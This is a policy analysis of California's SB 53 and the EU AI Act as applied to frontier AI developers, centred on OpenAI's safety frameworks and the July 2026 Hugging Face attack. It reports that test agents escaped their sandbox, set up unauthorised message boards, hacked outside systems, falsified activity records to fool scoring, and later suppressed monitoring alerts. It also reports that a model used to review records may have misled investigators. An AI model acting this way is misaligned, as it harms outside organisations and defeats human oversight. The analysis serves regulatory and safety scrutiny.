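The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

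### Missing risk ratings for GPT-5.6 and Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation.

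In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since broken the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

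OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

The missing tiers deprived readers of little information about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the new framework's upper tiers repeat the old one's thresholds almost word for word. A reader who knows that Astra is "critical" for cybersecurity can work out that it belongs in Tier 3. Readers cannot do the same for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, although it covers parts of the subject, such as AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides relevant evidence in its section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, but does not give the company's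 overall rating for loss of control. OpenAI expanded the caveats in that section six days after release.

It is less clear than the accusation suggests whether OpenAI had promised them that rating. The company writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". But it also writes, without those qualifications, that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of loss of control. It records its assessment results in what it calls a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report. The act requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments in that report, but OpenAI does not expressly promise anywhere to publish the tier itself.

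The answer may depend on whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately, which outsiders do not know. If it did, leaving the results out of its public summaries could breach the act's rules on transparency reports. If it did not, it may have broken its own framework, unless it can show that using the tiers was not "appropriate and practicable". The complaint about manipulation is weak either way, because the framework has no tiers for that risk.

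The California attorney general has not publicly responded to this allegation. He sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies, but the title page cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53.

### Who decides what the words mean

To obtain a penalty for GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the framework required the missing safeguards. SB 53 does not tell courts how to interpret a safety framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which here would be OpenAI, but they may not apply that rule to a framework, because it is not a contract. The attorney general would have to decide whether a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation justifies a long and uncertain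 case, although a win would also set a precedent for every other large developer.

Ambiguity also makes it harder to prove that a company lied. If OpenAI says it follows its framework, based on a reasonable reading held in good faith, the act protects that statement even if a court later prefers another reading.

When it is unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a model, the framework lets the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders, decide. Writing on behalf of the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a question before the model goes on sale.

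Numerical promises are harder to reinterpret. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework promising not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding, but anyone could compare the two numbers. A company that expects the state to make such comparisons has a reason to leave numerical thresholds out of its framework.

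### Whether the law rewards weaker promises

Critics object that a law that holds companies to their own commitments favours those that promise least. Anthropic's response to SB 53 gives this objection some support. Gallagher considers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. But shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but does not commit the company to any safeguards for them, and the detailed promises remain in the voluntary policy.

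OpenAI's two frameworks differ in a similar way. A model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is "high" in the Preparedness Framework and Tier 2 in the newer Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires specific safeguards at that level, including the one at issue in the Midas Project's February accusation. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designates as its framework under SB 53, requires no specific safeguards for Tier 2 and commits the company only to "appropriate" measures that keep risk at "acceptable levels". The Midas Project could not have made its accusation in the same form under that wording.

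The newer document is broader in other respects. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to SB 53's thresholds. It also makes loss of control a separate category. OpenAI wrote it to meet European rules as well as California's, so these changes can't be attributed to SB 53 alone. Legal requirements seem to have made OpenAI address more risks, but not promise much about them.

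Competition explains some of the weakening better than the law does. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old version had put the company under great pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Fear of a state penalty is an unlikely reason for the change, because Anthropic had already written a separate document for SB 53.

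OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

Gallagher doubts that mandatory audits alone would solve the problem, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed a compliance framework designed to be easy to follow. Gallagher points instead to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

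### What outside ratings show

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the organisation SaferAI, scored how much twelve companies were promising in their frameworks in December 2025, just before the law took effect. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

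A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field does not fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores rest partly on the researchers' judgement and measure companies' written policies rather than their actions.

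These results are evidence against the claim that SB 53 made frameworks vague, because most were vague already. They also show how little requiring companies to follow their own frameworks could achieve if the companies didn't change the wording.

Another rating from December 2025, the last Foundation Model Transparency Index before the law took effect, gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The index had changed some of its questions and added companies, so the drop does not reflect changes in behavior alone. The index also covers many subjects besides safety, such as training data.

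The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, found in its 2026 index, published after the law took effect, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This finding is consistent with both the critics' prediction and Kaplan's explanation that companies fear falling behind.

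None of these ratings shows that SB 53 has made companies' promises better or worse. The two from 2025 came too early, and the institute's finding includes no comparison with similar companies the law doesn't cover. A better test would apply SaferAI's criteria to the 2026 frameworks and score the documents companies wrote for the law separately from their voluntary ones.

### The duty to publish and explain changes

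Supporters can reply that SB 53 does not need to stop companies from weakening their promises, because it makes them do so in public. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, promises a changelog with justifications within the act's 30-day limit. A company that drops a safeguard must give an explanation that critics and legislators can attack. The same process gives companies an easy way to clarify their rules before releasing a model and so avoid disputes like the one in February. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have done this if its rules were unclear.

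How well this works depends on how honestly companies describe their changes, and Zhu's study found many omissions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes because it was incomplete.

The duty also applies only to the framework that a company maintains under the act. If Anthropic's framework is the Frontier Compliance Framework, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify removing the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company whose first binding framework is vague may also never need to weaken it.

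### How a false statement would come to light

The Midas Project made both allegations by comparing documents that OpenAI had published, and OpenAI itself had drawn attention to the problem in February. Comparing published documents cannot expose a lie that is consistent with everything else a company publishes. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for this reason, saying it provides "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance.

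A case at Google shows how little outsiders can check. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said Google had also run further ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model, but only Google could confirm this.

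An employee is therefore the person most likely to expose a false claim about tests or internal safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. This means many people could notice a broken promise, but the law does not protect them all equally.

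| Who reports | A breach of SB 53, including a broken framework | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected by SB 53 and the general whistleblower law | Protected by SB 53 |
| Other employees | Protected by the general whistleblower law | Not protected by either law |
| Contractors, including outside testers | Not protected by either law | Not protected by either law |

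The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that general whistleblower law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken the law and who tell a government agency or someone with authority over them. Because SB 53 makes a company's safety framework binding, an engineer who reveals that the company ignored it may now be reporting a breach of the law, and needs only reasonable grounds for thinking so. The engineer could therefore be protected even if the framework's wording is too ambiguous for the attorney general to prove a violation.

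The exclusion of contractors is harder to defend, because AI companies often rely on them to search for dangers in their models, as the institute notes. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards and found six techniques that defeated it on every test request. OpenAI published those results, but if it had misreported them, neither law would have protected any testers who were contractors for telling the state.

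Employees whom SB 53 covers may still hesitate to contradict their company's public statements, because they would risk a well-paid job without knowing what a court could award them for losing it. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the act for unclear remedies and for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts that its many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive.

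## The Hugging Face attack and the limits of incident reporting

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model that carries out a series of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking and, according to KQED, had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It meant each agent to work alone in a closed test environment, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

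METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the other 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test's automatic scoring worked.

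### Who learned what, and when

Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity two months earlier, in May. OpenAI's researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least that month. Yet it was Hugging Face that found the intrusion and stopped it. According to the complaint that the California Attorney General filed in November, OpenAI says it realised that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

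| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | From whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Its agents were behaving irregularly | Its own checks | Mission Local |
| Between 11 and 16 July | Hugging Face | An intruder was in its systems | Its own checks | KQED |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face had suffered an attack, apparently by AI agents | Hugging Face | KQED |
| By 21 July | OpenAI | Its own agents were responsible | Hugging Face's warning, then its own investigation | California Attorney General |
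| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI | Boone |
| 29 July to 16 August, in three visits | Outside investigators | How the agents behaved, mostly from 7 to 13 July | OpenAI's staff and records | METR |
| 10 August | State legislators | SB 53 had not required a report | Office of Emergency Services | Mission Local |
| 26 August | The public | The investigators' findings | METR | METR |
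| By 16 November | The attorney general | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, he alleges | OpenAI | California Attorney General |

It is unclear when California's government first heard of the attack. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but SB 53 did not require it to tell the state.

A legal duty to report would probably not have made OpenAI disclose the attack any sooner. It did so publicly about ten days after the attack began, within the 15 days that SB 53 allows for a confidential report. But Hugging Face had already gone public by then, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent. A reporting duty matters most when victims may not notice an attack or know who was behind it. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public found out only when Reuters reported it months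 later.

### Why the state said OpenAI did not have to report the attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told a joint hearing of the Assembly's privacy and cybersecurity committees on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly do not fit the attack.

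Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents later compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, but there are no reports of stolen weights or of injuries.

Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The act is meant to cover conduct like an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control, but nothing suggests that this attack caused harm near the required scale.

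Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that copied all of a hospital's patient records would not qualify. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI and others have since identified unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents to foreign government databases that hold health information.

The remaining kind of incident, deception by a model, requires no injury, and the state's conclusion about it is less certain. The deception must be aimed at defeating the developer's controls or monitoring and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". METR found that agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. The agents were experimenting with ways to fool the test's scoring system. It is debatable whether that counts as defeating OpenAI's monitoring, although the same records were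 evidence of what the agents had done.

KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, and its instructions limited agents to one specified weakness in each target. The state's better argument is that the attack did not materially increase catastrophic risk. But the act does not specify how large an increase must be or how to measure it. One could argue that the falsified records were minor experiments, or that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack for days is the sort of warning the legislature had in mind.

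The Office of Emergency Services defended a high threshold for reporting, telling Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Few people would disagree, but the office was discussing an attack by AI models on another company, which is different from a criminal stealing an AI company's customer list.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. SB 1047's audits might still have helped, because an auditor could have asked about the irregular activity in May even if no one had been hurt.

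### What the investigators agreed not to examine

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at the company, interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 agent records. This was far more access than SB 53 gives the state. Even if the attack had been reportable, the state would have received only a short description.

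OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, however. It confined the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the earlier warning signs in May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems in the week after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but left open "what OpenAI knew and when".

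OpenAI could also remove any non-public information beyond the general terms of the investigation. METR writes that nothing OpenAI removed was important to the conclusions, except where its report indicates otherwise. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its findings and considers the exercise an excellent precedent.

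Another weakness was that the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and being too charitable to the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has since said that a full investigation should trace the behavior to its causes, such as particular training runs, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months. Under SB 53, a company can refuse such an investigation or accept it on its own terms, as OpenAI did.

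### What the attorney general's lawsuit adds

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand answers that invited investigators cannot. His office announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

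The suit's two legal grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, describes the first as a law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under strict control. Public nuisance covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

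SB 53 does not appear to be part of the case. The complaint's title page and introduction do not mention it, and neither do Boone's and Lecher's reports of the filing. The state could still use it indirectly, because a breach of SB 53 might count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But Bonta has good reasons to rely on older laws. They offer more than SB 53's civil penalty, and they do not require him to show that the attack was a critical safety incident, when another state office had already said it was not.

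The most important new information in the complaint is Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation.

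These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and the number is hard to interpret. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, give the period the 80 cover or rank them by severity, so some may have been trivial. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" at a press conference, which could suggest that the others were comparable.

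OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said that since July the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. The parts of his statement that Boone and Barmann quote do not address the figure of 80.

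If the figure is roughly right, SB 53's incident rules leave out most of what a regulator would want to know about. The state obtained the figure by investigating an attack that the victim, Hugging Face, had made public. Without that announcement, the state might not have investigated.

Boone also reports a later discovery that could test the act's rule on deception. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this deceptively and outside a test, OpenAI would have to report the episode as long as it also met the act's vague condition about catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have reported it, but outsiders cannot tell because these reports are confidential.

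### Powerful models below the compute threshold

An incident also falls outside SB 53 if the model involved is below the act's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Legislators chose computing power as a rough indicator of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be, but it now looks unreliable. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with considerably fewer.

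SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards the total, but this does not seem to close the gap. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), cites Anthropic's clarification that its figures include training done after a model's initial training on text.

If even one of its models exceeded the threshold, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer and still need a safety framework for its frontier models. But the act would not require it to issue a transparency report when releasing a model below the threshold, report an incident if that model caused harm, or cover the model in its quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

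It is uncertain how many models this affects. The claim is only about "most" models, and a reply to the LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. Kaplan's statement also covers only Anthropic, so other developers may use more compute. It is also unclear how to count compute when a developer trains a small model partly on the output of a large one. If the large model's training counts towards the total, the small one may be a frontier model.

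The problem will probably grow as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take 1.5 × 10^26 in 2026 and 0.75 × 10^26 in 2027. The model trained in 2027 would fall outside the act, though it would be just as dangerous.

The practical effect may be small so far, because Anthropic voluntarily publishes information about its models. But SB 53 would not stop it from publishing less about models below the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the definitions to become outdated, and noted that the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature to change which companies the act covers. To make that change, the legislature would have to pass an amendment.

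A disclosure rule would need a better measure of which models to cover. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A threshold based on a company's research spending, like the one Anthropic proposed in 2025, would avoid this problem by covering all of a large developer's models, though many of them are harmless.

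### Disclosure before release

Because SB 53 requires a transparency report only at release, OpenAI might never have had to publish anything about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The attack is therefore strong evidence for requiring disclosure while a model is still used only internally. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no way to know about the risk. OpenAI itself has since asked California to extend SB 53 to training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026).

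SB 53's confidential summaries are meant to cover internal use, but they follow a three-month schedule. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and a summary could arrive many weeks later. The quality of the summaries is also uncertain. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

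A duty to report the warning signs in May could have given the state nearly two months' notice of the July attack, but it is unclear what the state would have done with it. SB 53 gives no agency the power to stop a test, and the Office of Emergency Services might not have recognised that unauthorised message boards could lead to an attack. Even OpenAI, which has far more expertise, apparently did not recognise this.

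Anthropic's voluntary disclosures suggest that companies can say more about internal models without giving away how they work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) summarises an August document in which the company described two unreleased models, one of them for internal use only and somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In December Anthropic published results for unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

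Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers also publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what its own risk teams have, and to have them report incidents. But as in METR's investigation of OpenAI, the company decides what outsiders may see.

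### Too many reports, or too few

The main objection to a lower reporting threshold is that regulators would receive so many trivial reports that they would miss the serious ones. This is a real risk if the threshold is very low. OpenAI's July test involved tens of thousands of agents, and a rule requiring a report on every agent that broke an instruction could have produced more than a thousand reports from that test alone.

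Eighty incidents, however, is a manageable number. If five developers each reported 80 a year, the state would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. A small expert staff could read that many, and aviation regulators already collect far more near-miss reports. The objection is a good reason to choose the threshold carefully, but a weak reason to require reports only after someone is injured.

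The legislature could, for example, require a report whenever an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. Companies could apply this rule without estimating catastrophic risk. It would cover the attacks on Hugging Face and the German website, as well as similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed. Minor misbehaviour inside a developer's own systems could go into the periodic summaries.

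A more serious difficulty is that companies required to report the incidents they discover have a reason to look less hard for them. OpenAI did not notice an attack by hundreds of its own agents until the victim told it. According to CyberScoop, METR has testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. Any lower reporting threshold would therefore have to come with a minimum standard of monitoring, because otherwise the company that monitored its models least would have the fewest incidents to report.

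## The European Union's confidential reports to a regulator

Confidential reporting under the European Union's AI Act is the main alternative to public disclosure. Developers send their most detailed information about risk to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and publish much less. The office can demand more information, and since August 2026 it has been able to seek fines. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to European regulators, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, although California's SB 53 did not require it to tell the state.

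### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

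The act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides more. Signing is voluntary. A developer can show that it complies with the act by following the code, but one that does not sign must show this another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on systemic risk.

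Like SB 53, this chapter requires a safety framework, but it specifies the contents in more detail. For each main risk, a developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will reach a higher tier. The developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

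Under the code, a company still decides which risks are acceptable, and the vaguest promises in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework use the code's vocabulary. But the company must justify its decision to a regulator, which receives the unredacted framework within five business days and can challenge it.

### What the AI Office receives

A developer that has signed the code must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, whereas a Model Report must include:

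- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all test results relevant to those risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test;
- the safeguards, their limitations and the measures against theft;
- how the company uses the model, including to build or test other models;
- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months;
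- any discovery, such as a much more efficient design, that changes the risks from AI more widely.

The random samples could be especially useful because an official who reads them may notice that a test was too easy or that the model misunderstood the task, problems that a summary score would hide. Developers may redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

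The public is entitled to much less. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive material. The public may also learn some details from independent evaluators, because the code requires developers to give these evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer does not have to give this access if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Developers cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

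Like California's transparency report, the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack might never have needed one. The six-month development plan in a report on a released model could still have alerted the AI Office to that research model.

### Lower thresholds than California's

The European rules cover more models than SB 53 and a wider range of harms.

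| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No revenue threshold, but smaller companies can give less detail | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; loss of control |
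| Scale of harm | No fixed number for systemic risk; one death can be a serious incident | For catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

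Europe's lower compute threshold will take longer to become outdated. Suppose again that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, starting from 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025. A model of that ability would fall below California's threshold in 2027 but stay above Europe's until 2030.

The experts who led the drafting of the chapter worried instead that the rules would cover too many models. They had assumed the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier for developers to contest, or explore measures based on capability. Their concern is reasonable, since a small regulator could waste its time on models well behind the frontier. But raising the threshold to California's level would exclude most of the models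 Anthropic released in 2026.

### What OpenAI reported, and what it did not

China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's code sets deadlines that run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
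- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

A developer must report an incident even if there is only a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. SB 53 requires only a short description.

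The code includes cyberattacks that injure nobody, so it fits the Hugging Face attack much better than SB 53 does. It is less certain whether the AI Act itself covers such attacks. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. The act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is why *The New York Times* described the attack as a murky area for enforcement, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

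A few of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had already released. If all of them had run on the unreleased research model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not need to report the attack. But Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may still apply to a model kept in-house. The code tells developers to report incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

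OpenAI did not report two other incidents. Its agents took over a German website, and in May 2026 its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

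Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly. The act leaves room for this because it defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or "serious harm to property", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined. The EU's rules produced a report that California's did not require, but both leave the company to judge first whether an incident counts.

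It is also unclear how much the AI Office learned from the report. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). OpenAI may have filed its report after that post, or Benifei may not have known about the report.

### Who signed the code, and the objection that it is too burdensome

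The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, objecting that other parts of the code, especially those on copyright, would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, though it must still comply with the act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act.

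Meta's complaint about scope has some basis. Article 55 does not mention free access for outside evaluators or forecasts of when a company's models will become more dangerous. But the code is voluntary, so a company that thinks a measure goes too far can propose another way to meet the underlying duty.

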